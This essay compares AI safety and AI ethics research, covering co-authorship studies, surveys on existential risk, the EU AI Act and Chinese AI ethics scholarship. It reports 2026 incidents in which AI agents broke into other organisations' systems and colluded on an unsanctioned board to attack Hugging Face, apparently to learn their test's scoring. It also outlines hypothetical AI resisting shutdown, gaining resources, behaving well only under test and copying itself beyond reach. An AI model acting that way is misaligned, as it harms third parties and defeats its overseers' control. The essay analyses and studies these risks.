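Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) matched both.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers, linking co-authors. Of these links, 83.1% joined researchers from the same camp. The camps were also further apart than chance would suggest. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the camp labels were shuffled at random.

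The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers, and those same papers create the links between authors. A joint safety paper counts towards both co-authors' labels, so co-authors tend to end up in the same camp automatically. An author with only safety papers can't have a co-author with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would appear on both records. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, since it breaks the connection between labels and papers. The study also found that 51% of authors in the network had matched keywords from both sides, which suggests more mixing.

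Roytburg and Miller also argue that a small number of people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration has little to do with the divide.

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of influence. Their results therefore don't show how much the two camps read each other's work, and the camps could cite each other often while rarely writing together. The simplest and most reliable finding is that fewer than one paper in ten used the vocabulary of both camps.

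### The argument for existential risk

The argument starts with the fact that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most intellectual work, including AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that progress could speed up until nobody understands or controls the resulting systems.

Goals are also hard to specify. Developers train a model largely by rewarding behaviour they like, and it may learn something other than what they meant. A customer service model rewarded for closing complaints may learn to close them without solving the problem. Such a mistake is more dangerous in a very capable system, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on, gains resources and prevents people from changing it. Safety researchers call this tendency for different goals to lead to the same behaviour "instrumental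 convergence".

The mistake then has to go unnoticed. People may miss it because the system's work is too long or complicated to check, or because the system behaves well only during tests. Competition makes this more likely, since a company that stops to investigate a suspicious result may lose its lead.

Finally, the loss has to be permanent. Engineers can usually repair a software failure and try again, but they might not be able to if an AI system copied itself to computers beyond its owners' reach or came to run services that people couldn't live without.

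All four steps have to happen, so their probabilities multiply, and moderate disagreement about each step can become much larger disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the conclusion at about 66%, while someone who gives each step 30% puts it below 1%.

Researchers also differ in how well they know the argument for existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts. Learning the argument may persuade people, or worried people may read more about it.

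### What surveys of AI researchers show

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophe rather than extinction. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and could change their answers. The table shows the five risks they considered most severe if companies and governments take no further precautions.

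| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Concentrated power and false information are familiar subjects in ethics research, so the list includes concerns from both camps. The experts also disagreed widely. When each chose three top concerns from all 24, the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

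These percentages are easy to misuse because a "catastrophe" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a software failure might cause without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could favour this for many reasons besides fear of extinction.

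The usual source for researchers' views on extinction is still a survey from October 2023, before today's AI agents existed. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey's extinction question to 241 AI models and used the survey as the benchmark for human researchers.

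The most general question was how likely advances in AI were, with no time limit, to wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version. Half of them therefore said 5% or less, while the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the mean to reach 16.2%, a split that is lost when the result is summarized as "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance."

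More than half of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also said that the nearer dangers of misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

Even if worried people were more likely to reply, that probably didn't produce the 5% median. The invitation didn't mention risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The response rate was 15%, though, so some bias is still possible.

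AI Impacts also compared respondents by where they had taken their first degree. The median was at least 5% in each of the groups that had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia, and those who had studied in Asia gave higher figures than the rest. This is some evidence against the idea that only Western researchers worry about extinction. But "Asia" covers far more than China, and a researcher who studied in Beijing may now work in California. The survey also covered technical AI researchers around the world, so its overall median does not represent English-speaking academics, least of all those in law and philosophy.

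### Objections and replies

Many critics consider the whole argument speculative. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For example, an engineer who thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing today will close it. Price's reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction merely because it is unlikely, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the probability is practically zero or that nobody can estimate it.

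The published estimates do give grounds for that last complaint. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects several, including one below 0.01% from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites figures of 50% and 70% from two people who have worked at leading AI companies. As the table shows, people are often estimating different things.

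| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus, March 2026 | about 3% | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit |
| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next 100 years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | Extinction | None stated |
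| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years |

Even careful authors confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* presents Ord's figure as a probability of extinction, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent collapse that some people survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" has several meanings and that estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop.

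The wording of the question also affects the estimates. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the gap suggests that many answers were rough guesses.

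AI Impacts accepts that these forecasts are unreliable but defends asking for them. People used to claim that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction, and the survey disproved that. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, even an unstated one. That seems a fair defence of the survey, but it doesn't justify treating 5% as a measurement of the risk.

Other critics ask who benefits from talk of extinction. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru regards it as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that it helps the companies look responsible while reducing the pressure on them to fix present harms. Company leaders' behaviour lends this some support. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic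 and Elon Musk of xAI have suggested risks of roughly 10–25% and have continued to build AI.

Still, a convenient claim can be true. Bengio, who works at a university, gives similar warnings, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools to slow down their own industry. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Hilliard and colleagues attribute much of the fear of AI to poor education about it and recommend more "AI assurance", and Hilliard works for an AI assurance company. Arguments about motive can also be rather far-fetched. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers reason about AI risk, includes one who blamed talk of extinction on male status anxiety.

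### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument is the objection that most divides safety and ethics researchers. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, focusing on unlikely future disasters uses up money, talent and public concern that could help people whom AI is harming now, many of them from marginalised groups.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks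 and benefits of AI.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

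In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, which used a larger American sample, found no such drop.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about biased algorithms. It can't show what years of such coverage would do, or how a foundation divides its budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation an open question. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas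 can make documented harms less visible. To settle that part of the dispute, someone would have to track grants, hiring and regulators' time over several years.

### The agent incidents of 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. In one case, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how their test was scored.

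These incidents make two steps of the argument for existential risk harder to call speculative, because the agents pursued goals their developers hadn't intended and oversight failed to stop them in time. But the developers did regain control, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether a loss of control could be permanent. Not all of the incidents involved deception, either. In its September assessment of four break-ins by its own models, Anthropic described reckless pursuit of a task and found no attempt at concealment.

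An ethics researcher could reasonably describe the same events as a present harm, in which companies' unsafe tests hurt other organisations. Both camps therefore have a reason to study these incidents, though the incidents don't prove either camp right about where to focus.

So far the incidents have influenced the debate mostly through investigations, company reports and public warnings. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Academic authors have begun to discuss such warnings. In an October essay, the mathematician Klainerman discussed several, including Williams's estimate of 70%, which a news site had reported the month before. In November *Large language models put existential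 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* described extinction as a mainstream scientific question, but its figures for human researchers came from 2023. To learn whether the incidents changed researchers' minds, someone would have to ask the 2023 question again.

### Whose views these are

Forum posts and statements from AI companies are the easiest English-language sources to find and quote, and readers abroad often mistake them for the view of English-speaking academia. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports the opinion of one company employee. *Pacing the Frontier* gives the views of its 1,171 signatories, who work at AI companies, while many academics in the field study other questions.

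Advocates sometimes present concern about an AI catastrophe as agreement about how likely it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes an open letter, statements by company leaders and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Many of the other 62% may still have thought the threat worth addressing, but the figure doesn't show a consensus about how large it is.

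Self-selected groups can differ even more from the wider field. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the discussion, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. The questions differed slightly and were asked more than two years apart, but people who attend an event on existential risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

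Journals give a different impression. Of the 81 English-language studies in the *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)*, only eight have titles that mention existential, catastrophic or extreme risks, or artificial general intelligence. Twelve name the EU's AI Act or its draft. The list is also biased, since it includes many European authors, covers only texts that discuss the concept of risk, and omits nearly all preprints. A fair sample of English-speaking scholarship would include conference papers, journal articles and preprints from both safety and ethics researchers, and would count authors at AI companies separately from those at universities.

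## What European researchers write about: rights, privacy and regulation

Legal scholarship and technology assessment shape much of what researchers in the European Union write about AI risk. Legal scholars ask whether a system violates people's rights and who has to prevent that. Researchers in technology assessment ask how a technology changes the society that adopts it. Both groups can begin this work without predicting how capable AI will become. Some researchers in the European Union also work on extinction, and they all share journals and conferences with their English-speaking colleagues.

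### From a right to a duty

A rights-based analysis begins with a right the law already protects, such as privacy or equal treatment. The analyst then asks how a particular system could violate that right, whom the violation would affect, and who should have to prevent it.

European lawyers used this method before the current wave of AI, mostly in data protection. d.pia.lab, a laboratory founded at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 2015, combines law with ethics, philosophy and surveillance studies to work out how organisations should assess threats to privacy (d.pia.lab, 2025). *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) examines how a similar assessment covering all fundamental rights entered EU law, and proposes elements for a template.

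For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who develop, sell or use AI in areas such as asylum, education and employment. It found that many of the developers and users did not know how to assess risks to rights. FRA also wants regulators to interpret "AI" broadly, because even simple systems can discriminate.

### A hiring tool under the AI Act

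When a company buys software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, the rights at stake include equal treatment and data protection. Software trained on past hiring decisions may repeat the discrimination in them, for example by ranking women or people with disabilities lower.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as high-risk. Other software in a personnel department could fall into any of the other three levels.

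| Level of risk | Example at work | What the Act does | Since or from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Software that infers workers' emotions | Bans it, with narrow exceptions | February 2025 |
| High | Software that ranks applicants | Imposes duties on developer and employer | 2 December 2027 |
| Limited | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions | Requires disclosure that it is AI | 2 August 2026 |
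| Minimal | Software that finds discriminatory wording in job adverts | Adds no specific duties | – |

The developer of the ranking software has to manage its risks, train and test it on suitable data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer has to give that oversight to someone competent and tell applicants about the software. (In Jiang's comparison, European papers also proposed human oversight more often than Chinese ones.)

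A small change in what a tool does can take it out of the high-risk category. In examples from the European Commission, software that only schedules interviews is exempt because its task is narrow and procedural, and so is software that looks for bias in past decisions using anonymised records. A background check that profiles applicants is not exempt, even if a person formally reviews the result. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants authorities to apply these exemptions narrowly so that they don't become loopholes.

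Article 27 of the Act also requires some employers to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some users of AI in credit scoring and insurance. A city council that ranks applicants would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary supermarket chain would not. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises this limited scope and the weak procedural safeguards.

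As of December 2026, though, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone. In July, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The Act's bans do apply, including a new one, in force since 2 December, on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent. Until the high-risk rules take effect, rejected applicants must rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data.

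Not all European legal scholars want stricter rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. CECU and FRA worry about gaps in the same rules. Both sides assume the law should deal with these harms, but they disagree about how much paperwork preventing them requires.

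### Technology assessment and responsible innovation

Legal analysis works best when someone can point to a victim and a right. It is much harder to apply when millions of people slowly lose a skill by relying on AI software, because they all chose to use it and nobody broke a law. Researchers in technology assessment try to notice such effects early.

Grunwald (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces technology assessment to the US Congress, which introduced it in 1972 to get scientific advice on technology. Congress closed its assessment office in 1995, but several European parliaments have one. Grunwald runs the German Bundestag's office and a research institute in Karlsruhe. Assessors advise politicians, organise public debates and work with engineers who are still designing a product.

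In each case they study the technology together with the people who use it. Someone assessing the hiring software might ask whether recruiters stop reading CVs themselves, or whether applicants start tailoring their CVs to the software. A related movement, responsible research and innovation, tries to raise such questions while researchers can still change the design. It has critics in Russia as well as followers in Europe.

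### Grunwald on gradual disruptions

Grunwald's paper is about "gradual disruptions", in which damage builds up slowly until something that seemed stable suddenly fails. A worn bridge, for example, can carry traffic for years and then collapse without warning, as one did in Dresden in 2024. Grunwald thinks AI could cause several such disruptions.

The clearest example is dependence. Card payments began as a convenience, but once shops stop taking cash, customers have to pay by card, and nobody can buy anything if the internet fails. Grunwald believes modern societies probably became completely dependent on digital systems long ago. The disruption remains latent because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

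Another example is the loss of skills. People tend to trust a calculated result over an experienced colleague, which psychologists call automation bias. An official who always accepts the software's recommendation gradually loses the ability to judge cases without it. The recommendation then becomes the decision in practice, even if the law leaves that decision to the official. This is a problem for the AI Act because human oversight is one of its main safeguards.

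Grunwald also describes how it could become unclear whether a driver, a programmer or a regulator is responsible for an accident, and how surveillance in the name of security could slowly remove freedoms. Systems that learn from past data might lead societies to plan for a future that resembles the past. Competition might leave people too little time to think about these problems.

The strength of evidence for these examples varies. Grunwald considers dependence on digital systems a fact and says the loss of skills is observable, but calls the disappearance of responsibility only a fear. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements. A "latent" disruption is also hard to disprove, because a society that works well might be stable or about to fail.

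Grunwald's paper is most useful on how to act on weak evidence. Grunwald argues that researchers shouldn't wait for better knowledge, since some developments may become irreversible. In 2006, for instance, worries about the internet's effect on democracy were still fairly speculative, and evidence came later. But Grunwald also argues that a mere suspicion doesn't justify high priority, even if the suspected outcome would be a disaster. The paper doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, which is also the main question in the dispute about extinction.

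### The Karlsruhe review of existential risk research

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews research on existential risk and examines what it assumes about AI, the future and society. All three researchers are affiliated with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and they completed the review in 2025.

In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 publications, or 188 without duplicates. They cut these to 110 after reading the abstracts and to 81 after reading the papers. (These are not the 81 studies in the *Supplementary Materials* inventory.) At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded its assumptions on a common form.

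They concluded that the papers mostly depict AI in speculative and human-like terms. Many papers treat AI as a rival that will overtake people, and cite its success in games such as chess as evidence. A considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, self-awareness or something similar, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire it. Papers often give a date or a probability for artificial general intelligence without clearly defining the term.

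Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, companies and politics that AI development depends on. In one exception, David Thorstad argues that limits on hardware and research productivity will slow AI's growth.

Bareis and colleagues advise researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society now. They list questions to ask of any paper on existential risk, including what would prove that humanity had lost control, who owns the infrastructure, and whether the author gains from drawing attention to the danger.

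These are good questions, because a forecast of runaway AI that ignores who makes the chips leaves out something that could stop it. But the evidence that speculation "prevails" is weaker than it looks. Bareis and colleagues write of "many" or "few" papers without giving counts. They also searched for terms related to catastrophe in databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, which leaves out many preprints on alignment. They admit that the databases omit some views, but they mean the views of critics of existential risk.

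The review is also unfair to some of the people it criticises. Longtermists usually argue that future people matter equally and that there could be far more of them, but the review describes longtermism as the belief that the lives of possible future people are more valuable than those of people alive today. It also names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among those whose ties helped bring existential risk into US policy, though he has publicly dismissed fears of extinction.

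The criticism about consciousness doesn't apply to arguments that depend only on what a system can do. Leonard Dung, a philosopher working in Germany who is in the review's sample, describes dangerous systems as better than people at things like planning, persuasion and hacking. A system could have all these abilities without being conscious. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people could see that the agents were out of control without knowing whether they were conscious.

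### The case for studying unlikely catastrophes

Researchers who study extinction can accept most of the Karlsruhe questions and still reject the advice to look elsewhere. Bareis and colleagues note that analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the loss by its probability. By that measure, a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people is eight million expected deaths. Huw Price's argument that worse outcomes deserve attention at lower probabilities relies on the same calculation.

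Nobody knows whether 0.1% is the right number, so any result calculated from it is also a guess. Bareis and colleagues add that such numbers make guesses look scientific. These are fair criticisms of the numbers, but not knowing the probability is also a reason to do research. Societies can learn about biased hiring tools from the people those tools harm, and then fix the tools. They can't learn about extinction after it happens, so the evidence has to come from experiments, theory and smaller accidents.

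This reply justifies studying the risk but doesn't by itself justify expensive precautions. Grunwald seems right to demand more than suspicion for those. Bareis and colleagues also make the distraction argument, which has some force when budgets are limited. How much to spend therefore depends on what the research finds, and the incidents of 2026 have made at least some further research easier to defend.

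Another reply comes from Bajgar and Horenovsky, whose paper is also in the review's sample. They propose basing long-term AI safety on "negative" human rights, such as the rights to life and to security of the person, which forbid others to interfere. An AI system that killed everyone would violate everyone's right to life. Their approach covers self-driving cars and far more capable systems, and needs no definition of superintelligence. A European lawyer could therefore take the risk of extinction seriously without adopting longtermism or predicting when machines will surpass people.

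### Loss of control in European law

The EU's AI Act deals with loss of control as well as the present harms the EU is known for regulating. Its preamble mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to belong in the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

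A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The Code defines loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. Much of this vocabulary comes from the safety research that Bareis and colleagues criticise.

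The Code treats loss of control in a very European way, by assigning duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment requiring each company to decide who owns a risk, who supports and monitors its management, who oversees it and who checks that the arrangements work. The report interprets these terms as a lawyer would a statute, from their ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and their purpose, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

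The rules for general-purpose models are further along than the ones for hiring tools. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

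The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

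### European scholars who work on extinction

Some academics in the EU argue openly that AI poses an existential risk. Dung, one of the most pessimistic authors in the Karlsruhe sample, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bajgar and Horenovsky, who wrote about negative rights, worked in Oxford and Prague respectively, so their paper belongs to both the English-speaking and the European literature.

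Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the scientific panel that advises on enforcing the AI Act, has long studied extinction risks at the University of Cambridge. Classifying research by workplace puts his in the English-speaking group, even though it now informs European regulation. EU institutions may therefore take loss of control more seriously than a count of papers by EU scholars would suggest.

No count of European papers on extinction seems to exist, and the Karlsruhe review doesn't sort its sample by country.

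### Dependence on American technology

European concern about technological sovereignty is partly economic. Mario Draghi estimated in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that the EU relied on other countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In the 2025 EuroStack report, Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone proposed European alternatives at every level, from chips and cloud computing to AI models.

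European regulators also depend largely on American companies to learn about the dangers of the best AI models available in Europe, because those models are American. Gao Ya's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories, including three European policy organisations and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report about their computing power and test results.

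This worry is about dependence on foreign suppliers, whereas Grunwald worries about dependence on any digital system, because it might stop working whoever built it. A French model on German servers would protect Europe against a decision in Washington, but if it failed, an official who could no longer judge a case without software would be just as helpless. Some Europeans share Russian officials' fear that a supplier abroad could switch their systems off. But the Europeans are mostly concerned with infrastructure and market power, and much less with protecting traditional values from foreign models.

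### Differences inside the EU

There is little evidence on how national literatures within the EU differ. In *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) searched Web of Science in October 2024 for research on governing the kinds of AI that the Act bans or treats as high-risk. They kept 510 papers and assigned each to the country of its corresponding author. The United States had the most, with 84, followed by China with 76. Germany had 20, Italy 18, Spain 15 and the Netherlands 14. Even on the subjects the Act covers, most of the English-language research seems to come from outside the EU.

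The topics suggest some national specialities. The Netherlands had four of the 47 papers on policing, borders and justice, and Germany had nine of the 186 on education. But a single research project could change such small numbers, and they show only which uses of AI people studied, not which dangers they stressed. France is missing from the list of leading countries, which ends with Taiwan at nine papers. French scholars may write less on these subjects or write about them in French.

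## What Chinese social scientists and lawyers write about: privacy, equality and state security

Privacy and discrimination, the usual subjects of European legal scholars, are also the most common topics in China's social science journals. The best evidence is *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (Zhu, 2022; also cited as 2024, when it reached print), a review that Jiang later used as a template. Junhua Zhu, of the University of Turku in Finland, read 262 Chinese articles and coded them by hand.

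### Zhu's count

Zhu searched CNKI for "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理) in CSSCI journals from 2011 to 2020, found 328 articles and discarded 66 as irrelevant. In the rest, Zhu marked every passage that raised an ethical issue, mentioned a real case, proposed a remedy or cited a guideline. Of the 328 articles, 289 came out in 2020 and another 36 in 2019, so the review mostly shows what Chinese scholars were writing two or three years before ChatGPT.

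| Issue | Count | What the authors typically discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Intrusion into private life, including by surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | Price discrimination, unequal access to AI, monopolies |
| Human agency | 88 | Machines as moral agents, or machines that surpass people |
| Responsibility | 58 | Who answers for harm, such as a driverless car's accident |
| Security | 50 | Malfunctions and national security |
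| Freedom | 49 | Filter bubbles, uniform teaching and judging |
| Autonomy | 42 | Dependence on AI in daily life |
| Unemployment | 41 | Lost jobs |
| Legality | 39 | AI's place in criminal and intellectual property law |
| Transparency | 37 | Algorithms whose workings nobody can see |

One article could raise several issues. The top three are too close for their order to mean much, since a second reader who judged a dozen articles differently could put human agency first. The drop from 88 to 58 is more meaningful.

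Some of these words mean something different in Chinese usage. Chinese authors who write about equality are mostly concerned with customers and social classes. Their favourite example is *dashuju shashu* (大数据杀熟), which Zhu translates as "big data backstabbing", where an online shop uses customers' records to charge them different prices for the same product. Other authors worry that poorer people will lack access to AI, or that technology companies will become monopolies and widen the gap between classes. They usually mention sexist and racist algorithms in passing. A European article about software that ranks women lower and a Chinese article about personalised hotel prices would therefore both count as work on equality.

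Very few of the authors used the word "freedom" (自由), and those who discussed surveillance as a threat to personal freedom called it a privacy problem. The high count for privacy contradicts the common claim that people in China don't care about it.

"Human agency" covers questions such as whether someone could marry an AI, whether a machine could be a moral agent, and what would happen if machines overtook human intelligence. This category comes closest to existential risk, but it includes both fears of superintelligence and questions about robots' legal status, so the 88 is not a count of scholars who worry about extinction.

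Most of the security issues were technical failures in systems that people use. But nearly half of the passages under that heading concerned national security: AI could speed up an arms race or make war more likely, and terrorists or hostile foreign powers could use fake videos to manipulate public opinion.

### Whose failures the articles discuss

Fewer than half of the articles (120) mentioned a real case of AI causing trouble, and most of those cases were foreign. Google came up 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21. Among Chinese companies, ByteDance (which owns TikTok) came up eight times, the dating app company Momo seven and the search company Baidu five.

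The figure for Google exaggerates the contrast. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at Go, accounts for 28 of Google's 41, and authors cited it as a threat to human agency although it had harmed nobody. Facebook and ByteDance make a better comparison, because authors criticised Facebook over privacy, equality, security, freedom and transparency.

Chinese scholars had plenty of domestic cases to write about, though famous foreign cases attract scholars everywhere. Zhu lists China's first lawsuit over facial recognition, headbands that monitor schoolchildren's brainwaves, and the death of Wei Zexi, a student who had tried a cancer treatment promoted on Baidu. The articles also contained very little about government-run AI, such as facial recognition for surveillance or the social credit systems. Authors may have avoided these subjects or journals may have rejected articles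 about them, and Zhu's data can't distinguish between the two. Either way, the low counts don't show that Chinese scholars are unworried about state surveillance.

### Law before international cooperation

Of the 262 articles, 166 proposed remedies. The most common was structural reform (73), a broad category that includes ethics committees, algorithm audits, penalties for misuse and subsidies for responsible products. New legislation came next (69), followed by new ethical principles (52), clearer accountability (45), technical fixes (39) and, last, international cooperation (23).

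Zhu finds the low figure for cooperation worrying, given the tension between China and the United States. The figure may be low partly because people who write in Chinese law journals are mostly addressing Chinese lawmakers, companies and officials. These authors do read foreign rules. They cited the EU's data protection law 43 times and its ethics guidelines for AI 40 times, but the Chinese government's own AI principles only 21 times. They mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics 37 times.

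Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences. Zhu concludes that computer scientists, engineers and mathematicians are missing from China's discussion of AI ethics, but the articles came from journals in CSSCI, a social science index, which made that result almost inevitable. The review is good evidence about social scientists and philosophers but provides almost none about engineers.

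Some Chinese scholars have complained about the gap themselves. In *Research progress and trend on the artificial intelligence ethics in China* (2022), Lu Yi and Cui Zhongliang criticised the field as unsystematic, out of date and cut off from practice.

### Should AI serve human interests alone?

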